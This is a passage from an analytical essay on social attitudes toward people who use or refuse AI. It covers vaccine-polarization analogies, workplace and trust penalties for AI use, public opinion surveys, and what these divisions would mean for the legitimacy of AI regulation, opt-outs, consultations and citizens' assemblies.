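He had also asked how connected people felt to others who had made the same choice about the vaccine.

| Who is rating whom | Raters who feel no connection to their own side | Raters who feel a very strong connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccinated people rating the vaccinated | −1 | +18 |
| Vaccinated people rating refusers | −3 | −26 |
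| Unvaccinated people rating refusers | 0 | +20 |
| Unvaccinated people rating the vaccinated | −2 | −9 |

People who felt no connection to their own side rated everyone about the same, so different choices alone were not enough to make people dislike each other. Causation could run either way, though, since disliking refusers may make a person feel more attached to the vaccinated.

### Which way hostility over AI might run

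The vaccine studies suggest that hostility between AI users and refusers could be one-sided, but they don't show which side it would come from. *The unvaccinated face discriminatory attitudes world-wide*, from Aarhus University, suggests that vaccinated people saw the unvaccinated as free riders who enjoyed the return to normal life without helping to bring it about. It is hard to see people who refuse to use ChatGPT as free riders. Users have little to fear from them, but refusers may believe that users are helping to put artists out of work. On that reasoning, hostility would come mainly from refusers.

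However, one explanation Jungkunz discusses is that people who feel the public consensus is behind them identify more strongly with their side and find it easier to vilify the minority. If AI use becomes nearly universal, this could make users more hostile to refusers.

Refusers might also direct their anger at AI companies rather than at users. *Polarization in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Willemsen, Serafini and colleagues, 2025) measured hatred of people with a different vaccination status on a scale from 0 to 4. Vaccinated Americans averaged 1.45 and unvaccinated ones 0.55. But a second study found that unvaccinated people expressed more hatred of the government than vaccinated people did. AI companies would be the obvious equivalent of the government here, and many of the refusers' objections are already about how companies behave.

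### How people judge colleagues who use AI

People judge employees more harshly for using AI at work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes them in more detail. In one of the experiments, 1,215 people read about an employee who had received help from AI, help from a coworker, or no help. They rated the employee who used AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others.

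Another experiment tested whether this affected hiring. The 1,718 participants chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing their own pay would depend on how well their chosen candidate performed. Participants who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to choose daily users.

This result is the closest to evidence of two camps, since each side favored its own. But how useful people find AI also affects whether they expect an AI user to do better work, so both sides could have been choosing the candidate they thought would earn them the most. The lodger experiment doesn't have this problem.

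The last experiment suggests that the penalty for AI users more likely comes from honest beliefs about performance than from hostility. When the job was manual, such as writing notes by hand, people who didn't use AI thought AI users were lazier and a worse fit. When the job was sending personalized emails, the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it. Someone who disliked AI users as a group would presumably rate them lower for both jobs.

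All these participants judged strangers from a short description. Reif and colleagues don't know whether a coworker long known for hard work would lose that reputation by starting to use AI.

### Trust and getting caught

Admitting to AI use also lowers trust. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, describes 13 experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Saying that a human had checked the AI's work did not prevent the loss.

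Schilke and Reimann found that even frequent AI users lost trust in people who disclosed using it. People with favorable attitudes to technology lost less trust, but still lost some. This can be consistent with the hiring experiment, in which frequent users preferred other users, because one experiment measured trust and the other measured hiring preferences. For example, a student who uses ChatGPT every day may think it makes people more productive and still feel cheated when her professor grades with it.

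If AI users also penalize other users, dislike between the two camps can't fully explain the penalty. Trust also fell further when someone else exposed a person's AI use than when the person disclosed it. The person had used AI in both cases, so the extra loss can't come from being an AI user and most likely comes from having hidden it.

Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* also suggests that users judge one another harshly. It reports that 94% of knowledge workers had used AI in the past month, but colleagues were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend AI users for high-visibility projects. If nearly everyone uses AI, most of those colleagues must too. In companies that celebrated AI, the tendency to see users as lazy almost disappeared. Atlassian sells workplace software with AI features, so it has an interest in that result.

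### Prejudices that AI use may bring out

Some of the penalty may come from existing prejudices about gender and age. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers judged identical computer code. They rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues, by contrast, found that the employee's age and gender made no difference.

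*Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* offers a possible explanation for the unequal penalty. People tend to picture AI users as wealthy, white, masculine and young. AI use seems normal for someone who fits that picture, but others may suspect a member of a marginalized group of using it to cover for a lack of ability. If so, AI use would be a new excuse for people to look down on groups they already looked down on.

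The penalty could also shift from users to refusers. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard at work, people can infer less about someone from the fact that they use it. By the same logic, refusing to use it would become more revealing. If nine in ten people in an office use AI, the tenth will stand out, and colleagues may wonder whether she is slow or stubborn.

### Friends and family

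Outside work, people care more about what someone's use of AI suggests about a relationship. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), who found that using AI for social tasks can make a person seem to care less. Using it to write code or organize a schedule drew far less criticism.

But people who use AI this way can see it differently. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) interviewed people who had all used AI for advice on communicating with others. A few thought it insincere when someone else did so, but most took it as a sign of effort. One almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. Refusers might have reacted differently, but the study included none.

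Users sometimes feel that others look down on them. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), 13 people who had used AI for emotional support described stigma or conflict with others over it. One worried that it would be embarrassing if anyone saw. These accounts show what users believe other people think of them, which may be harsher than what other people actually think.

### AI art, political campaigns and online insults

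People often react badly to things made with AI, which is different from disliking AI users. In the survey Kennedy reported on, people said whether finding out that AI had made a painting they really liked would make them like it less. Someone could answer yes and have nothing against a friend who makes pictures with AI.

The same is true of political campaigns. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about being contacted by a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. People judged the chatbot more harshly on five of six measures. For example, they found it less acceptable and trusted the organization behind it less. They also disliked openly persuasive campaigning, so part of their objection to AI may be the feeling that someone is trying to manipulate them.

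Online insults are weak evidence of mutual dislike too. People call refusers Luddites, but "clanker", which spread on social media in 2025, is an insult for robots and chatbots rather than for the people who use them. A few people can make a word popular online, often as a joke, and its popularity doesn't show how the people who say it treat their neighbors.

### The missing survey question

Surveys of how people feel about AI users or refusers as groups are hard to find. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) gives Americans' answers to 23 questions from April, including whether they could beat a chatbot at picking stocks and whether they knew anyone who had used AI for therapy. None of the published questions was about their opinion of people who use AI or refuse to.

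Of the four signs of a camp, only the gap in attitudes is clearly present, and it may not be growing. There is some evidence that people's views on different uses of AI are correlated, at least among those who see AI as a moral issue. A few people call themselves AI vegans, but nobody seems to have measured how many others identify as users or refusers. The experiments show that people think less of someone for using AI in particular situations, which is much weaker than hostility to a group.

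A survey could fill most of this gap by adapting two existing questions. The first would follow the Brexit wording: "Some people now think of themselves as AI users, and others as AI refusers. Do you think of yourself as an AI user, an AI refuser, or neither?" The second would follow Jungkunz and ask respondents how likeable they find an imaginary person who uses AI every day, or one who has decided never to use it. Randomly varying that person's party would show whether party or AI use matters more. Describing some of the imaginary people as not interested in AI would also help show whether respondents dislike refusing AI or just not using it.

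The survey would have to be large. If refusers are at most 10% of adults, a sample of 1,000 would include about 100 of them, and perhaps 50 would rate the AI user. In Jungkunz's study, about 350 unvaccinated people rated the vaccinated, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. With 50 raters, the margin would be about 7.4 points (2.8 × √(350/50)), too wide to detect the 6 points of dislike he found. Matching his precision would take about 7,000 people, or a survey that deliberately recruited extra refusers.

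## What each outcome would do to the legitimacy of AI rules

Governments are already writing rules for AI, and some people will dislike whatever they decide. Whether those people go along with the rules depends partly on how many they are, why they object and how often decisions go against them. The four forecasts differ on all three.

### Deserving acceptance and getting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which here means how widely people accept a law, from normative legitimacy, which means how much the law deserves their acceptance. Suppose AI companies secretly draft a weak safety law and advertise it so well that most people approve. In another country, an elected legislature passes a stricter law after open hearings, and most people resent it. The companies' law has more descriptive legitimacy, even though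 the legislature's law deserves acceptance more.

The sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known descriptive account of legitimacy. He held that a government is legitimate if people believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. He thought this belief made people obey more reliably than self-interest or habit did.

Normative theories are about when people ought to accept an authority. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than judging for themselves would. A doctor who wants accurate diagnoses can't test every AI tool herself, so a competent regulator that lists approved tools could have legitimate authority over her choice, even if she resented it.

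The political theorist David Beetham connected the two ideas by arguing that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs, which is a harder test than popularity. The secretly drafted law would fail that test if voters thought companies shouldn't write the laws they have to follow.

Surveys can measure only acceptance, usually as support for a proposed rule. Supporting a rule is easier than obeying it once it becomes inconvenient.

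### Why people accept rules they dislike

People may accept a rule because they had a say in it, because officials made it fairly and openly, or because it works. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Schmidt added throughput to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's earlier distinction between input and output, to cover the process between them. For an AI safety law, input would include elections, throughput would include published drafts and open hearings, and output would mean fewer accidents. Good results can partly make up for having little say, but a fair procedure can't make up for bad results. A corrupt procedure can discredit a rule even if it works.

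How a decision is made also seems to matter less than people hope. Swedish researchers ran 27 experiments on decisions such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools or give a class's money to charity. They varied both the decision and how it was reached. Getting the outcome they wanted raised people's willingness to accept a decision about twice as much as a better procedure did, even when that procedure was a direct vote. People who lost also tended to judge the procedure less fair.

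Democracies depend on losers' consent, the willingness of the losing side to comply anyway. PRIO's *Losers' Consent* summarizes a 2005 book by Christopher Anderson and colleagues, who compared 18 established democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. People who had voted for the losing side supported the political system less than those who had voted for the winners. The book argues that losing does more damage in new democracies, where losers have had less practice at it.

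Some AI rules need hardly anyone's consent. A law requiring companies to test their most powerful models needs only a few companies to cooperate, and refusers don't have to do anything. Rules about AI in classrooms or hospitals need many more people to go along with them. Adopters can also evade rules they oppose. If a government banned a popular chatbot, some of its users would download another model and run it on their own computers.

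### If refusal fades

If AI refusal fades the way internet refusal did, most people will be able to judge AI rules partly from their own experience, and refusers will be too few to influence elections. Refusers will probably lose disputes over AI in schools first, then in workplaces, then in government offices.

Repeated losses may do more harm than single ones. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* reports an experiment on referendums in which three losses made people see the political system as less legitimate. The losers came to doubt that the process was fair, even though it was democratic.

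The number of people who repeatedly lose votes on AI depends on how strongly their views on different AI questions are correlated. Suppose 30 out of 100 people lose each of three votes. If people judge AI case by case and their views on the three questions are unrelated, only about 3 people lose every time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%), compared with 30 if the same camp loses each vote.

If refusers dwindled to a few percent, their resentment would hardly affect the overall acceptance of AI rules. The rules could still be unfair to them, because a group's needs can matter even when the group is small. Many countries require ramps, for example, though few people use wheelchairs. Refusers arguably have a weaker claim to accommodation than wheelchair users, because they could choose to use AI, but some of the remaining non-users would be people who couldn't afford it or manage it.

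Non-users may also be easy to overlook because many have no settled view of who should regulate AI. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 42% of non-users were not sure, compared with 28% of heavy users.

### If refusal becomes a moral identity

Neither a fair procedure nor a good safety record is likely to satisfy people who refuse AI on moral grounds. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews several experiments on how people with strong moral convictions respond to authority. In one, a group decided on a donation to a charity whose aims either matched or contradicted the participants' views on abortion. Among participants with strong moral convictions about abortion, whether they thought the decision was fair depended on the charity's aims and not on whether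 they had a say in it.

Respect for an institution doesn't do much to make people accept its decisions either. After the US Supreme Court ruled on assisted suicide in 2006, people's moral convictions about the issue were a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the court. Another experiment measured behavior instead of stated opinions, though the offense was minor. People read about a legal decision and filled in a questionnaire with a pen the researchers had given them, and they were more likely to steal the pen if the decision went against their moral convictions.

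If a new testing law halved AI accidents, someone who refuses AI because of how companies obtained their training data would have no more reason to accept it in her daughter's school. A law making the companies pay artists might change her mind. Scharpf argued that when people's deeply held convictions are at stake, governments may need very powerful arguments to prevent civil disobedience or violent protest.

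Such refusers probably make up less than a tenth of adults, but they could have disproportionate influence. Skitka and colleagues cite an analysis of 21 data sets, covering 39,085 people, in which people with stronger moral convictions about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote or engage in activism. People with such convictions are also less willing to compromise and less supportive of politicians who do. Moral conviction could have the same effects on adopters. Someone who believes that people will die if medical AI is delayed may be just as unwilling to compromise by accepting a pause.

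### If the parties form the camps

If the two camps divide along party lines, AI rules could change with every change of government, as has already happened once. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Companies have little reason to reorganize their work around a rule they expect to last four years.

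Trust in regulators has changed sides too. The table gives the share of each party with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

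In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, but by 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to doubt it. Trump's return to office is the obvious explanation for most of this 29-point swing. The parties also moved apart by 13 points on AI companies, perhaps because Democrats had come to see the companies as Trump's allies.

Even so, most Republicans doubted that a government led by their own party could regulate AI. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 57% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters.

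One advantage of party conflict over moral refusal is that the losers can expect to win eventually. A Democrat who dislikes Trump's AI policy has a reason to obey it and wait for the next election. However, the rules would be unstable, and distrust can spread beyond the rule that provoked it. After the fight over COVID-19 mandates, many Republicans turned against school vaccine requirements that their party had long supported. An unpopular AI law could similarly discredit existing rules on privacy or medical devices.

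Politics affects support for AI rules in Europe as well. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate.

### If most people stay worried

Shared worry would make it easy to pass some kind of AI rule. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and only 9% opposed them. Since 91% also said that guardrails are important, a politician takes very little risk by promising them.

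It is harder to tell which guardrails people want. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third weren't sure. The phrase "independent safety standards" also doesn't specify who would set them, what companies would have to show, or what would happen to a model that failed. People who agree on the phrase may disagree once a specific standard requires them to give something up.

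### Which rules people choose

In a July 2026 study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI regulation. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, then chose one from each pair and rated both. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

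| Choice | Overall preference | Gap | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety or innovation | Safety | 12 points | No statistically significant preference in China |
| Governments or firms | Governments | About 3 points | Slight preference for firms in Brazil; no significant preference in India or South Africa |
| National or international | International | About 3 points | National preferred in China; no clear preference in the US |

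A 12-point gap means that people chose 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation ones. But in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, people chose safety about 61% of the time:

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 = 0.605

By the same calculation, respondents chose governments over firms only about 53% of the time. A clear majority favored safety, but it was much smaller than Quinnipiac's 86%. Quinnipiac asked people whether they would accept slower development, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg made their respondents give up a proposal that would strengthen innovation.

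Left-right ideology affected neither people's support for regulation nor the kind they preferred, while those who saw AI as riskier favored safety more. This fits the forecast of shared worry better than that of a split by party. However, the researchers measured ideology with three questions about economics, and party loyalty may matter in the United States even where economic views do not. They also didn't compare users with non-users, and drew their samples from commercial online panels.

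Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and follow rules that match public preferences. That is plausible, given how much outcomes mattered in the Swedish experiments, but their own experiment measured what people preferred, not whether they would follow the rules.

### Opposition to data centers

Data centers show what can happen when many people are worried and have something specific to oppose. In its two 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked people whether they would oppose new data centers in their area.

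| Opposed to new local data centers | February–March | June–July | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 49% | 61% | +12 points |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | +12 points |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | +15 points |
| Non-users | 53% | 64% | +11 points |
| Heavy users | 48% | 60% | +12 points |

Opposition rose by a similar amount in every group in the table. The increase was just as large among people who answered both surveys, which means many of them must have changed their minds. By August, Democratic-led New York and Republican-led Texas had both paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

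The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that in March seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data center, far more than opposed a nuclear power plant. This doesn't contradict the 49% opposition Annenberg found in the spring, because another 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose a neutral option, and 70% of those who took a side were opposed.

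Much of the opposition to data centers must come from people who don't live with the noise. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents live near one. That doesn't show that neighbors mind less, since few Americans live near a data center. People also object to data centers outside their own area. In Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026), 62% opposed continuing to build them in the United States.

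The pollster Seb Wride, quoted in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) from the technology policy think tank ITIF, thinks opposition to data centers reflects "growing concern about AI in general". But the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country did not rise between Annenberg's two surveys, which is evidence against growing concern. More likely, people who were already worried found something they could act on. Residents can go to a planning meeting about a data center, but there is no similar meeting about how fast companies train new models. Worries about electricity bills and water could also have grown independently of concern about AI.

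If this is why people oppose data centers, blocking construction gives them a say but not the rules they want. A company that can't build in one county may build in another, and its models will be no safer.

### Consent when refusing is hard

The philosopher John Locke held that nobody should come under a government's power without consenting to it, though he thought tacit consent was enough. In 1748 David Hume objected that a poor peasant who can't afford to leave his country hasn't agreed to its government by staying. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule just by not jumping into the sea.

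An employee who must use AI or lose her job is in a milder version of the same position. Employers usually choose tools, such as an accountant's spreadsheet, without asking for workers' consent. She has a better case for refusing if the AI monitors her, learns from her work in order to replace her, or requires her to do something she thinks is wrong. American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless the burden on the business is substantial, and this can cover moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. If refusing AI becomes part of people's moral identity, more refusers could seek accommodation on those grounds.

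AI that companies switch on by default raises a different problem, because people may never decide whether to use it. In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent to organ donation across Europe. They found that 12% of people had consented in Germany, where they had to opt in, while more than 99% counted as consenting in Austria, where they had to opt out. Austrians can't have been eight times as willing to donate, so most people in at least one of the countries must have kept the default. A company that turns on an AI assistant in everyone's email likewise can't treat a low opt-out rate as approval.

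People have the least choice with public services, since they can't, for example, file their taxes with a different agency. Non-users are also the least likely to think AI will improve these services. In the spring, 12% of them expected it to make government services more effective and 40% expected it to make them less effective, compared with 36% and 24% of heavy users.

Kate Devlin's survey found that 70% of UK adults thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. She argues that people need "meaningful ways to consent" to it. According to King's College London, she wants people to be able to choose when AI is applied, how it interacts with them and how to opt out where it matters.

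### The case for opting out, and the reply

A right to opt out would let people with strong objections live under AI rules without having to persuade everyone else. A patient could ask for a doctor who doesn't use AI, or a benefits claimant for a human caseworker, while everyone else carried on as before. It could also reduce how many people lose repeatedly, because a refuser who lost a vote on AI in hospitals could still avoid it in her own treatment. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gave people a limited right, with some exceptions, to opt out of important decisions made entirely by machines.

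The main objection is that AI affects people whether or not they use it. Someone who never opens a chatbot can still lose her job to one, fall for a faked video or pay more for electricity. She can also benefit from a drug that researchers found with AI. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents in a fraud crackdown, during which it used a self-learning risk model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. None of those parents had chosen to use an algorithm, and many would not have known that one was involved.

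Opting out can also cost taxpayers money, because human caseworkers must be kept available and each decision they make becomes more expensive if most people use the automated service. Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for a preference, though they might feel differently about paying for people who can't use the system.

Letting people opt out of AI also has a political drawback. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organization loses its most effective critics when the people who care most about quality can leave. If the most determined opponents of AI in benefits offices could all get a human caseworker, they might stop complaining about how the system treats everyone else.

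An opt-out works best for direct contact with AI, such as in a medical appointment or a job interview. For harms that reach everyone, people who refuse AI need a say in the rules.

### Who is missing from consultations

Governments often ask the public about AI through online consultations, and the respondents are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 80% of them are heavy users, 20% are light users and none are non-users. At the rates in Annenberg's spring survey, 32% would expect AI to make government services more effective and 26% less effective. Among the whole public, those shares were 24% and 31%. The consultation's results would show more people expecting AI to improve services than to worsen them, when the opposite was true of the public.

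The distortion would be smaller on regulation. At the summer survey's rates, about 64% of the same respondents would say the government had done too little, compared with 68% of the public. So a consultation full of adopters could still show support for strict rules, but it would miss many of the people who don't want AI in their benefits office.

Many of the missing people would be old, since a third of Americans aged 65 and over had not used AI in the past month. Others would be poor or struggle with online forms. Some young refusers might stay away because they assumed the government had already decided. Well-off professionals have the time and confidence to respond, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs gave safety less priority over innovation than others did.

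### Assemblies, disclosure and oversight

Citizens' assemblies can reach people who would never answer a consultation. Organizers invite people at random, choose a balanced group from those who accept, and give them several days to hear evidence and make recommendations. Random selection alone may not include enough refusers. If 5% of adults refuse AI, a randomly chosen assembly of 50 would include two or three refusers on average, and would have an 8% chance of including none (0.95 to the power of 50). Organizers can correct for this by balancing the group by AI use and attitudes. The United Kingdom's 2020 climate assembly chose its members partly by how worried they were about climate change.

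Very few people accept invitations to these assemblies, so those who distrust institutions may still be missing. An assembly also would not satisfy everyone on the losing side. Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome*, argue that assemblies should be compared with ordinary decisions by elected representatives, since losers are less satisfied than winners under any system. By that standard, small assemblies look somewhat better. Some evidence suggests they can make a decision seem more legitimate even to losers who only heard about the assembly.

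Acceptance also depends on how politicians respond to an assembly's recommendations. The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his coauthors found that listening to people and explaining a decision increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. But people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe that politicians had listened. An assembly might therefore increase acceptance most among uncertain non-users and reluctant users, and least among moral refusers, who would judge it by its conclusions.

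Disclosure rules, which require organizations to say when they use AI, are cheaper than an opt-out. An opt-out also depends on them, because without disclosure people don't know when to ask for it. But experiments have found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI, so organizations have a motive to hide their use of it or put the notice in small print. Telling a claimant that AI will assess her application also does little for her if she has no alternative.

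Independent oversight has the broadest support, partly because people have little trust in AI companies. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide whether to develop it. International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations all ranked above technology companies.

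Oversight could lose that support once it became an actual agency with a director. If the president could replace the director at will, confidence in the agency might reverse with each change of party, as confidence in the government has. Fixed terms and members from both parties would help, but would also make it harder for voters to remove overseers who did a bad job. Oversight also can't settle questions of consent. Even if an inspector confirms that a hospital's diagnostic tool is accurate, a patient who objects to AI will still want a doctor who doesn't use it.
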